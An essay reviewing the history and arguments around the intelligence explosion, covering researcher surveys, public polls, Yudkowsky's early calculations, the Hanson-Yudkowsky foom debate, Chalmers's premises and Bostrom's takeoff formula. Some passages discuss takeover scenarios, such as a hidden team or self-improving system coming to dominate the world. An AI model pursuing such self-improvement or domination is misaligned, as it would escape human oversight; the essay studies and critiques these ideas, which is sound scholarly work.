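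Horvitz later warned of the intelligence explosion his panel had doubted. In September 2026 he and 21 co-authors argued in a paper that automating AI research could set one off, according to Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026). His co-authors included the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. All of them wrote in a personal capacity. The summary in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* defines the explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. This is a lower bar than Good set when he used the phrase. He expected machines to leave human intelligence far behind, which a few years of progress in a few months might not achieve.

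### Surveys of researchers

A panel of 25 is small, and its members may have influenced one another. In 2012 and 2013 the philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed a larger group about superintelligence. They asked people to assume that machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and to estimate how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within the next two years and the next thirty. The median answers from the 170 respondents were 10 percent for two years and 75 percent for thirty.

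Fisher and Severini object to the sample. Only 31 percent of those invited replied, and about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's organisers had run. Bostrom relied on such surveys in *Superintelligence* after rejecting Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments, and Fisher and Severini suspect that the two men still influenced the book through the respondents. The survey gives this some support, because respondents drawn from a list of the hundred most cited AI researchers put the thirty-year chance at 50 percent, compared with 75 percent overall. But Fisher and Severini also quote Ben Goertzel's 2007 remark that "the vast majority" of AI researchers were deeply sceptical of Kurzweil's kind of optimism. That is hard to reconcile with their claim that Singularitarian thinking pervaded the field only a few years later.

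AI Impacts, whose surveys began in 2016, reduced the problem by inviting people who had published at leading AI conferences. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the 2022 and 2023 rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). Respondents rated how likely a version of Good's argument was to be broadly correct. According to this version, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up technology, including AI, and within five years this loop could "cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster". The median answer in both years was "even chance (41-60%)", as in 2016.

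They also asked how soon AI would be vastly better than people in all professions, counting from the date when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The table compares the median answers with those Müller and Bostrom received.

| Survey | People in the survey | Chance within 2 years | Chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 10% | 75% |
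| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 10% | 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 10% | 60% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 10% | 60% |

A takeoff lasting days to months would be over within two years, so the typical respondent gives it at most a 10 percent chance. The low figure is more striking because the AI Impacts question starts the clock when machines already beat people at everything, which should leave less distance to "vastly better" than a start from rough equality. The typical researcher in these surveys therefore doubts that the loop would be fast but takes it seriously, although "even chance" is also the obvious answer for anyone who has no opinion.

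Opinions about the intelligence explosion hardly changed between 2016 and 2023, but predictions of when machines would outperform people did. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year in which machines were expected to have an even chance of beating people at every task moved thirteen years earlier. OpenAI launched ChatGPT between those surveys, while Kurzweil published no new book on the subject, so new systems are a much more likely cause of the change than old forecasts.

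AI Impacts published its latest survey round in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the organisers invited 19,874 people and analysed 1,580 replies. The even-chance date had moved earlier again, to 2042. About half the respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Yet 34 percent chose faster progress as the best pace for the next five years, and 34 percent chose slower progress.

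Portfolio also cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. Researchers may assign a sizeable probability to an argument when someone presents it but seldom think about it otherwise. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field's methods, warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about AI and that different phrasings of a question produce substantially different answers.

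In a newer survey, 27 of 103 researchers (about 26 percent) thought that recursive self-improvement already existed, and another 21 percent expected it within two years. Only 6 percent thought superintelligence existed. Cybernews conducted the survey in the first nine days of October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the results. With so few respondents, the 26 percent figure could easily be off by eight or nine points through chance alone. The survey's definition of recursive self-improvement also required only that a system help to create a better version that could continue the process with little human intervention.

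People inside the companies may still hold much stronger beliefs. Noah Smith, introducing Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) on his blog, writes of a "widespread belief" in a fast takeoff among AI researchers, entrepreneurs and safety specialists. The AI Impacts medians don't support that for researchers in general, but Smith may be describing people the survey missed. The organisers of the latest round say their sample probably contains too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less at the conferences it draws on.

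### Polls of the public

Many Americans say that AI may escape human control. In October 2025 YouGov surveyed 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Sixty-three percent thought AI was somewhat or very likely to become too advanced for people to control, and 53 percent thought it was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites an AI Policy Institute survey in which 83 percent of Americans wanted to regulate AI or slow its development.

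These answers are much closer to Vinge's fears than to Kurzweil's hopes, although the press had mostly promoted Kurzweil's version. In a 2025 Pew survey that Portfolio cites, 17 percent of American adults expected AI to benefit the country over the next twenty years, compared with 56 percent of AI experts. The public also expects slower progress, and in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel it predicted less than the experts did on 71 percent of the questions. The public's median forecast was that generative AI would assist with 10 percent of American working hours by 2030, while the experts' was 18 percent. If the law of accelerating returns had shaped public expectations, the public's forecasts ought to be higher.

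People could have learned to fear intelligent machines from much older sources. Horvitz and Selman attribute this fear to popular novels and films. Hipple traces it through Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which manufactured workers exterminate humanity, and Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927). A September 2026 Bloomberg article, carried in Greek by Insider.gr, ties the spread of such fears to that summer's accidents at AI laboratories and to a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic. But YouGov had found majorities for both fears about nine months before the first of those accidents became public, so the news can at most have strengthened them.

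None of the poll questions described here was about where people got their beliefs. Pollsters could have learned something about Kurzweil's influence by asking the same question just before and just after *Time*'s cover story. Researchers could also give an extract from his book to a randomly chosen half of the participants in an experiment, then compare the two groups' forecasts some weeks later. That would measure the effect of reading him, but not how much he had changed the expectations of people who had never read him.

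The evidence is better for one small part of the public, science fiction readers. Vinge said in his 2012 lecture, which Hipple quotes, that science fiction writers were the first career group to feel the impact of the Singularity, "whether or not the Singularity actually happens". Many of their readers thought it very likely, so a supposedly realistic story that left it out lost credibility with them. Vinge was describing his own trade and gave no figures, but he did identify readers whose expectations had changed and writers who had to change their work as a result.

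### Debts and shared words in the companies

The clearest case of influence on a company's founder is that of Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he had formed his views on the timing of human-level AI around 2001, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He said the book persuaded him that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades, though he was recalling this more than twenty years later. Kurzweil's manuscript had the opposite effect on Bill Joy, who was alarmed by it and went on to argue for giving up the most dangerous research.

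Written acknowledgements are also good evidence, but they can blur what each writer contributed. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues credit Good with the idea of the intelligence explosion, and cite Vinge and Kurzweil as later authors who called it the Singularity. Their account establishes the debt to Good, but it also treats Kurzweil's Singularity as the same idea, even though Kurzweil's theory depends on smooth growth over a long succession of technologies.

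Shared vocabulary is weaker evidence. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, titled a June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" and wrote near the beginning that "the takeoff has started". He compared exponential progress to a curve that looks vertical ahead and flat behind, the point on which Kelly and Kurzweil had agreed in 2006. His picture of people getting used to one wonder after another is very close to Stiegler's story "The Gentle Seduction", and the titles are similar too. But Altman names none of these writers, and he could have picked up all these ideas from conversation in Silicon Valley.

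Fisher and Severini see the same debt in earlier writing by company leaders. Altman had argued in 2021 for "Moore's Law for everything", and Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, wrote in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that exponential technology would inevitably transform society. Suleyman tried to distance himself from the Singularity movement, but Fisher and Severini think he kept its main assumptions, including the step from faster chips to faster technology in general. The ideas are similar, but anyone who worked in computing during those decades could have generalised from Moore's law without reading Kurzweil. The influence may also have come through Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Altman, Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Peter Thiel endorsed.

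Some executives make similar forecasts without using the movement's language. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who predicted at Davos that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". His colleague Clark does use it. In *Import AI 473*, a September 2026 issue of his newsletter, he mentioned "the next phase of the AI takeoff" without explaining the term. He was discussing a strategy paper by the research organisation RAND about keeping American options open during "the transition to Superintelligence".

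Governments took up the vocabulary within days of that issue. In September 2026, Axios reported that the United States had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. The Associated Press reported that President Trump and six technology executives had signed a voluntary accord on "Super Intelligence". China's own statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", so the phrase was mainly Washington's choice. Company leaders had been using "superintelligence" for years by then, and its use in an official title doesn't show that anyone in government had read Good or Vinge.

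In May 2023 Hinton and many other specialists signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI. According to Fisher and Severini, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed steps towards global governance of AI less than two weeks later. He said that the alarm bells were "loudest from the developers who designed it". Guterres was responding to the people who built the technology, so any influence earlier writers had on him can only have come through them.

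### Inevitability and competition

Fisher and Severini focus more on how the belief affects the people who hold it. They separate "strong" believers, who think AI will inevitably transform society, from "weak" ones, who think this is only likely. A company or government that is certain somebody will build human-level AI has a strong reason to try to build it first. Each competitor's effort then convinces the others that human-level AI is coming. They conclude that if it does become inevitable, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

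This account is accurate only if the belief changed what companies did, which is difficult to show because ordinary business motives could have led them to do the same things. Selman's slides already listed strong commercial interest from Google, Facebook and Baidu among the reasons for faster progress, and a firm can invest heavily in AI simply because customers pay for it. The United States and China also had plenty of reasons to compete over a useful technology without any theory of the Singularity. The belief probably matters most where a company spends far more than its present customers could justify, but even then investors may expect large profits rather than runaway machine intelligence.

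Expecting an explosion can also make people want to slow down. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) describes how the September 2026 paper urged governments to act. According to Qubit, the paper called for companies to report how much of their research they had automated, and for governments to have ways of halting some AI research in data centres. Those proposals make sense only if people can still influence the outcome. Fisher and Severini's argument therefore applies to the belief that an intelligence explosion is inevitable, which a person can reject while still thinking one likely.

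In *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, the historian of political thought Apolline Taillandier (2021) finds three transhumanist accounts of historical change in mainly American sources from the 1960s on. She calls them Promethean, spontaneous and scalar. Each rests on a different liberal idea of what drives that change: individuals with unlimited freedom to remake themselves with technology, markets that bring order to scattered knowledge, or the rational adding up of everyone's interests over the long term.

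Her distinctions help explain a quarrel between Kurzweil and Yudkowsky in the 2000s. Kurzweil's vision of people merging with machines and escaping death looks Promethean, but his law of accelerating returns is closer to the spontaneous account, because inventors and customers produce the acceleration without anyone directing it. Someone who sees history that way has little need for a plan. Yudkowsky kept asking Kurzweil how anyone could affect the outcome. He was thinking of one decisive machine and its consequences for everybody, which fits the scalar account better. This interpretation of the two men's assumptions can't show how many other people came to share them.

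### The religious reading

Many critics have called the Singularity a religious idea. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued that popular writing on AI inherits the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which believers trapped in a corrupt world await a new one where they will live in perfected bodies. Kurzweil's version fits this pattern well, with an approaching date, a victory over death, and a universe that ends up full of intelligence. *Reflecting About "Mythical Pasts, Speculative Futures"* (Porter, 2020) reprints a 2013 essay that calls the Singularity "a secular rapture".

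Fisher and Severini report that Kurzweil, asked in a documentary whether God exists, answered, "Not yet." Fredric Brown had used almost the same joke in "Answer", a very short story from 1954 that Hipple reprints. In the story, engineers connect all the computers in the universe and ask whether there is a God, and the machine replies, "Yes, now there is a God."

The comparison fits Vinge less well. He expected the human era to end, offered readers no reliable way to be saved, and described several futures in which the event never happens. A critic can still call this an apocalypse without a heaven, but a pattern loose enough to fit both men would also fit most forecasts of great change. Such likenesses are easy to find, as Porter's own essay shows. He also describes Kurzweil's shape-shifting future human as the perfect consumer, who never tires of novelty, and compares the figure with Coyote,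 the trickster of Indigenous North American stories.

A forecast's resemblance to religion doesn't bear on whether it is true. Suppose astronomers calculate that an asteroid will hit the Earth in thirty years, and that only people in deep shelters will survive. Their forecast has a day of judgement and a small group of the saved, but the resemblance has no effect on the asteroid's orbit. Likewise, whether Kurzweil's projection of computing power is right depends on the price of computing.

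The religious reading can help explain why people believe. If the Singularity appeals to people because they fear death, the number of believers is weak evidence about whether it will happen. The same caution applies to those who expect catastrophe, since stories about the end of the world are just as old and attractive. Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues went further in 2012 and called belief in the Singularity "fideistic", meaning that it rests on faith instead of evidence. That would be a serious objection, but establishing it requires showing that the evidence is missing, and the comparison with religion doesn't show that.

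Geraci's more useful claim, quoted by Porter, is that "pop scientists" such as Kurzweil matter because they "frame public discussion of new sciences and technologies", whether or not their predictions are plausible. The AAAI panel is consistent with this, since it discussed Kurzweil's subject while rejecting his conclusion.

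## How philosophers and AI safety writers rebuilt the argument

Some members of the 2009 AAAI panel wanted researchers to define an intelligence explosion better. Over the next few years Yudkowsky, Chalmers and Bostrom all tried to. They kept Good's loop, in which a machine designs a better machine, but none of them relied on Kurzweil's long curve to predict its speed or date. Bostrom had distrusted such curves since 1998, when he gave Moore's law about fifteen more years of predictive power. He also pointed out that computing can't grow exponentially forever, because even colonists spreading at the speed of light would reach a volume that grows only as the cube of time. Without the curve, the three writers needed other evidence that each round of improvement would lead to another.

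### Four years to infinity

Yudkowsky started out much closer to Kurzweil. In November 1996, Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, announced an essay called "Staring into the Singularity" to the Extropians and recommended it to everyone on Earth. Its best-known passage is the series that Hutter later quoted, in which ever faster machines double computing speed with every two years of their own working time. In calendar years, the total time T is

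T = 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ...

If T is the sum of the series 2 + 1 + 1/2 + … in years, halving every term gives the same series without the 2 at the front, so T/2 = T − 2, and T = 4. Computing speed would therefore become infinite four years after machines matched human researchers.

Hanson identified the argument's weak point before the essay appeared. He suggested on the list that each gain in intelligence might be so much harder than the last that smarter beings would take longer to achieve it. Yudkowsky replied that "recursive Moore's Law" could overcome any increase in a task's difficulty, however steep. The next day Hanson answered that computer power isn't smartness, and that Yudkowsky still had to show why it would double every two subjective years.

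Later that month Yudkowsky (1996), in *Nanotechnology*, used the argument to calculate a date for the Singularity, this time with a doubling time of eighteen months. He assumed that a brain performs 10^17 operations a second and that computers had reached 10^12. Computers would need about 16.6 doublings, or 25 years, to match the brain, which they would do in late 2021. The ever shorter doublings after that would take three years in total, putting the Singularity in about 2025. In the same message he called these arguments "totally implausible". He said they were too optimistic because a dish of bacteria doesn't outweigh the world after four days, and too pessimistic because bacteria can't think.

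The hardware arrived ahead of this schedule, when the American supercomputer Summit passed 10^17 operations a second in 2018. But the doubling times didn't start to shrink, because a computer as fast as the brain was assumed to be still couldn't do a researcher's job, which was Hanson's point about power and smartness.

By 1998 Yudkowsky was describing the passage as an illustration of positive feedback, not a technical argument for it. In 2001 he told another reader that it was "a metaphor, not a projection". He now thought that a machine of human ability would probably need a couple of weeks, not years, because it could improve its software and absorb more hardware as well as run faster. He gave no calculation for this shorter estimate, although the earlier one had some arithmetic behind it.

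### Three schools

In *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), a post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, Yudkowsky complained that people kept mashing different theories together into "Singularity paste". He separated three of them and identified a modest claim and a strong claim in each.

| School | Modest claim | Strong claim | Main advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up | Smooth curves show when new technologies will arrive | Kurzweil |
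| Event horizon | Minds better than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict what such minds will do | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can create minds that are smarter still | The loop rapidly produces superintelligence before it meets physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

The modest claims support one another, but the strong ones conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law to 2099 and expects smarter-than-human machines before then is predicting what superhuman minds will do, which is impossible if the strong event-horizon claim is true. They are also assuming that those minds will improve computers no faster than people did, which contradicts the strong intelligence-explosion claim. Those two claims also conflict with each other, because anyone who predicts a rapid rise to superintelligence is also predicting what superhuman minds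 will do.

Yudkowsky illustrates the event horizon with Deep Blue, since anyone who could always predict its moves could play chess as well as it does. But a beginner can predict that Deep Blue will win. Good's argument requires only a prediction about results like this one, because it concerns how capable the machines will become, not which designs they will choose.

Yudkowsky's 1996 essay had combined all three schools. He applied the doubling time from Moore's law to Good's self-improvement loop, and he also wanted to convey the "utter incomprehensibility" of minds smarter than ours. After 2007 he defended Good's loop and mostly left the other two ideas for their proponents to defend.

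### One machine or a whole economy

Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed their argument in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts along with a transcript of a live debate from June 2011 and a summary by Kaj Sotala. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for an AI system improving its own abilities very quickly.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected machine intelligence to make growth much faster, but they disagreed about who would get the gains. According to *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, their live debate was about whether those who reached an intelligence explosion first would, as Yudkowsky argued, quickly control a much larger share of their world than the pioneers of farming and industry had.

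Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that develops a set of tools that improve one another. It keeps the best versions to itself and plans to stay hidden until it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools never seem to have made it radically more productive, even at building tools.

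Hanson thought that a useful tool depends on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users, so a team working alone has to improve faster than everyone else combined. He compared a mind to New York, where the roads and pipes may be in the wrong places, but few people would leave for an empty city that was better planned. Britain began the Industrial Revolution without gaining much on the rest of Western Europe, and since then information has become easier to share and economies more interdependent. He therefore thought it quite unlikely that a single team could go from tiny to taking over the world in a few weeks.

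Yudkowsky replied that in all these examples the inventor had stayed the same. Natural selection produced cats and dinosaurs, but they hardly changed how natural selection works. People invented science and writing, but still have much the same brains as the first farmers. An AI system that could redesign itself would improve the inventor along with the inventions, so he thought earlier growth rates were a poor guide to what would follow. Hanson had predicted that the economy would double every month after the next great transition, whatever caused it. Yudkowsky called this "sheer Kurzweilian thinking", because it treated the graph as more basic than the causes of growth.

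Yudkowsky's best argument for a single system concerns communication. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees can't do what one person can. Language helps people cooperate, but it carries much less information than the connections inside one brain. If an AI system could use extra computing power to become one larger mind instead of running more separate minds, it might outperform a community that had far more computing power in total. Yudkowsky also expected AI systems to have trouble exchanging what they had learned. Two systems that saw an apple for the first time would store the idea in different forms, so each improvement would mostly benefit the system that made it.

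The Engelbart case fits both accounts. Sotala compares the problem to Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. If 90 percent of a team's work becomes a thousand times faster and the rest stays the same, the team as a whole speeds up only about tenfold. Even at 99 percent, the gain is about ninetyfold. Engelbart's tools left most of the work to human brains. Yudkowsky's scenario requires a system that can do nearly all of its own development, perhaps including making chips. He suggested that advanced nanotechnology might make this possible, so his scenario depends on another technology that doesn't exist.

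Yudkowsky also claimed that a self-improving system's ability would stay flat below some threshold and go "FOOM" above it. The mathematics doesn't support such a sharp division. In a growth equation with an exponent of 0.5, for instance, ability grows several-fold in a decade without levelling off or exploding.

Both men were partly wrong about how AI would develop. Hanson was right that a capable system needs an enormous amount of content, but he had defended Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense knowledge by hand, and today's leading systems learn from raw text. Yudkowsky had expected a good design to learn from raw data in roughly this way, but passing on what a system has learned is much easier than he expected, because developers can train one model on the output of another and now often do. Rival companies have also stayed fairly close together, as Hanson would predict. None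 of this shows what would happen if one company's system could do all of its own research before its rivals' systems could.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

The 2013 book ends with Yudkowsky's technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which treats self-improvement as a form of investment. A system can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better methods of thought. These let it do more thinking, and it can reinvest the extra thinking in the same way. Yudkowsky called the size of this gain the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and proposed that the dispute was really about how those returns change as a system improves.

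In 2007 he had compared the loop to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each event triggers others. If a system finds 100 improvements, and each makes possible an average of 0.9 more of the same size, it will eventually find about 1,000 in total and stop. If each makes possible an average of 1.1 more, the tenth round brings about 260 and the fiftieth about 11,700. A small difference in the returns decides whether the process dies out. But the comparison doesn't establish how long each round takes, so even a chain reaction could be slow.

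"Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" considers human evolution, Moore's law and the progress of chess programs as evidence about the returns on using intelligence to improve intelligence. Yudkowsky wanted each side to write down its growth curves and state which ones history had already ruled out. This was very different from "recursive Moore's Law", because he now treated Hanson's old worry that improvement gets harder as something to measure.

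He doubted that the difficulty rises steeply, mainly because of evolution. In the 2008 debate he argued that selection pressure on the human line had been roughly constant, yet each further step in intelligence hadn't taken exponentially longer. This is some evidence against a barrier between apes and people, but the pressure may not have been constant. Intelligence may have brought larger rewards as our ancestors became more social and made better tools. Even if progress was steady up to the human level, we can't infer that it would stay steady above it.

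### Chalmers's premises

In a 2010 paper, Chalmers set out the argument in steps so that people could dispute them one at a time. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
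2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Someone could therefore accept every step of his argument and still expect a slow takeoff.

A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. Hutter agrees with Chalmers that a lack of interest is the most likely defeater, though Hutter doesn't think it very likely. Chalmers's conclusion holds only if there are no defeaters, which makes it much easier to defend but less of a forecast. Vinge had argued that competition would overcome any attempt to stop, whereas Chalmers allows that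 such an attempt might succeed.

He offers two main arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so engineers working deliberately ought to be able to produce something comparable. Both arguments give more support to the possibility of AI than to any particular date for it.

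The second premise relies on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction isn't extendible, because parents can't refine the process to have more intelligent children. Copying a brain may not be either, since a perfect copy is only another person, perhaps a faster one. Chalmers thought that if people produced AI by machine learning, they could probably improve the learning algorithm and extend the learning process soon afterwards.

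In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Walsh (2016) argues that this step confuses the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at doing tasks. Deep learning had made computers far better at recognising speech, but that skill did not improve deep learning itself, which people still had to do. He was right about speech recognition, but a system that can program and run experiments is different. By September 2026, Horvitz and his co-authors wanted companies to report how much of their AI research they had automated.

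Walsh also observed that progress at the time came largely from bigger networks and more data. He meant this as a point against Chalmers, but it supports the second half of Chalmers's claim, that people could extend the learning process. Developers later built much better systems by spending more on the same general method. This takes a great deal of money and computing power, so it isn't easy in every sense.

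The intelligence explosion depends on the third premise. Chalmers supports it with a "proportionality thesis", which says that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can design another that is 10 percent more intelligent than itself, the gains compound. Good left this step undefended, but Chalmers argues for it by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. The difference in their abilities was fairly small, but Turing helped to invent the computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance.

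Turing's example supports the thesis less than it seems to. He worked when the basic ideas of computing had yet to be discovered, and an equally gifted person today would probably make a smaller difference. His case shows that a little extra ability can matter enormously at one moment, but the thesis depends on the advantage lasting through many rounds as the problems change.

Chalmers discusses obstacles that could make a premise false even if everyone wanted to proceed. Intelligence may have an upper limit, people may be just short of the level at which the process takes off, or the returns may diminish. The growth may also occur in the wrong abilities. A system could keep getting better at designing chips, for example, without its understanding of people improving to match.

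### Speed, intelligence and what would explode

Chalmers also distinguishes an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines is more intelligent than the last, from a speed explosion, in which each generation is faster and so designs its successor in less time. Either could happen without the other, though together they are more powerful. He imagines a machine that needs two subjective years to build another that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. If every successor can do the same, both speed and intelligence become infinite within four years.

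Nearly all the dramatic effect in this example comes from speed. After seven generations the machines are 128 times as fast, but their intelligence has not quite doubled, and eleven days remain. Their intelligence passes ten times its starting level about four seconds before the end. If each generation took at least a month, that tenfold gain would take more than five years.

Hutter, a computer scientist, asks what anyone would notice if computing speed exploded. He imagines a society of software minds in a simulated world. If its owners speed up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice no change, except that the outside world seems to slow down. People watching from outside see the activity become too fast to follow, and eventually it may look like random noise to them, so neither group experiences an explosion of intelligence.

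If only the minds speed up, however, they have more time to think between events, so they should make better decisions, but they also receive less new information for each hour of thought. If the extra computing power goes into adding minds, each individual stays as limited as before. The society as a whole might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but Hutter sees no clear rule that larger groups make better decisions. A forecast of more computing power therefore leaves open how much intelligence will increase, and whether the increase will be in individuals or in the society as a whole.

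Intelligence may also have an upper limit. Noughts and crosses has a perfect strategy, and thinking faster can't improve on it. Chess has one too, though it takes too much computing to find. Hutter and Shane Legg had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed it as a number between zero and one. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score on this scale. No real computer could run AIXI, but other agents could get closer and closer to its score.

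Whether a rise towards such a ceiling counts as an explosion depends partly on the scale. If successive systems score 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 out of a possible 1, the gains shrink. Measured by 1/(1 − score), however, the same systems score 10, 100 and 1,000. Walsh similarly notes that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Forecasters can avoid the problem by predicting a practical result, such as how long a system takes to design a better chip. Hutter doubts that people are close to the ceiling but says he can't rule it out. If they are far below it, machines could surpass them enormously and still stop at a finite level.

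### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom avoided the word "singularity" because people used it in too many senses, and because it had picked up utopian and almost religious associations that had nothing to do with his argument. He wrote about an intelligence explosion and a takeoff instead, and summed up the takeoff in one formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

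Optimisation power is the amount of well-directed effort that goes into improving the system, whether from people or from the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If two teams work equally hard and one makes half as much progress as the other, its system has twice the recalcitrance.

The feedback loop comes from optimisation power, the top of the fraction. People do most of the work of improving the system at first, but at what Bostrom calls the crossover point, the system starts to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else does. Suppose that from then on optimisation power rises in proportion to intelligence, so when one doubles, the other does too. If recalcitrance stays the same, the rate of improvement also doubles, and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance doubles too, intelligence rises by the same amount each year. If it quadruples, progress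 slows down. If it halves, the rate quadruples, and under the formula intelligence becomes infinite at a definite date.

Bostrom thought recalcitrance might be low around the human level. Programmers might be missing one key insight, and a system would improve suddenly once they found it. There might already be far more hardware available than the first capable program needed. A machine that learned to read with real understanding could also work quickly through everything people had written. The last possibility looks less likely to cause a sudden jump now, because developers have trained systems on huge amounts of text from the start, so the gain from reading came before the supposed takeoff.

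Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. A slow takeoff, which he thought improbable, would give governments time to negotiate and try out new rules, while in a fast one people could use only the preparations they had already made. The duration also affects Hanson's question about who gets the gains. A project with a six-month lead could complete a takeoff lasting days before its nearest rival began, but the same lead would matter much less in a takeoff lasting thirty years.

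The formula organises the dispute but can't settle it, because nobody has an independent measure of recalcitrance. A forecaster who sees slow progress can always say that recalcitrance was high. The formula also treats improvement as one quantity, though new software, chips and experimental data may each meet a different kind of resistance. Using it to make predictions requires an estimate of how recalcitrance changes as a system improves, which is the same unknown as Yudkowsky's returns.

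### Is the human level special?

Many of these arguments treat human-level AI as a turning point, which Walsh calls vanity. Human intelligence is one region on a scale that runs from cockroaches through mice to people. Since people differ in intelligence, he asks whether runaway growth is supposed to begin at the average level or at that of the smartest person ever. He accepts that a tipping point may exist, but sees no reason to place it at the human level.

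Bostrom and Yudkowsky draw the opposite conclusion from the same premise. If the human range is only a small part of the scale, a machine that reaches the bottom of that range needs to improve only a little more to pass the top. People might think progress had suddenly sped up, even though the machine was improving at the same rate as before. This explains why a system might not pause at the human level, but not why it should accelerate afterwards.

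A better reason to expect acceleration around the human level is that human researchers currently improve AI, so a machine that can do their work as well and as cheaply adds to the number of researchers. Such a machine would need the ability of a good AI researcher, but it could still be worse than most people at cooking or comforting a child. Some of the work will be easier to automate than the rest, so the transition would probably be gradual. Walsh's objection works against a sudden threshold but not against a gradual transition.

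Walsh's argument about diminishing returns is more serious. A system's gains might keep shrinking, like the halving gains that could stall Good's loop, so that it improved forever but never more than doubled its original intelligence. He thinks AI research usually follows this pattern, with easy gains first and much harder ones later. People also find it much easier to learn a skill than to become better at learning in general. Yudkowsky could reply that people can't redesign their own brains, which was his reason for thinking that self-improving AI would differ from everything before it. But an AI that can redesign itself won't necessarily find better designs easily.

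Other limits matter less, because a machine can surpass people without finding perfect solutions. Walsh notes that no amount of exponential growth will make certain problems solvable, and that even a superhuman mind will handle some badly, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov without solving chess. Walsh expected machines to reach superhuman intelligence within thirty or forty years, though perhaps only through slow and painful human programming. He rejected runaway growth, so his forecast is much closer to Hanson's side of the 2008 debate than the title of his paper suggests.

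### Thorstad on the growth premise

The philosopher David Thorstad develops this doubt at length in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He interprets the hypothesis as the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than an average person. This requires rapid growth through many rounds of self-improvement. Thorstad argues that such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and that Chalmers and Bostrom don't provide it.

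He also gives reasons to expect slower growth. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. One part of the process that can't speed up may hold back the rest, and machines need limited supplies of energy and materials. Computing power also tends to bring diminishing returns. In fields such as chess and weather forecasting, it has had to grow exponentially for performance to improve at a roughly steady rate. This pattern is close to Vinge's half-serious counterpoint to Moore's law.

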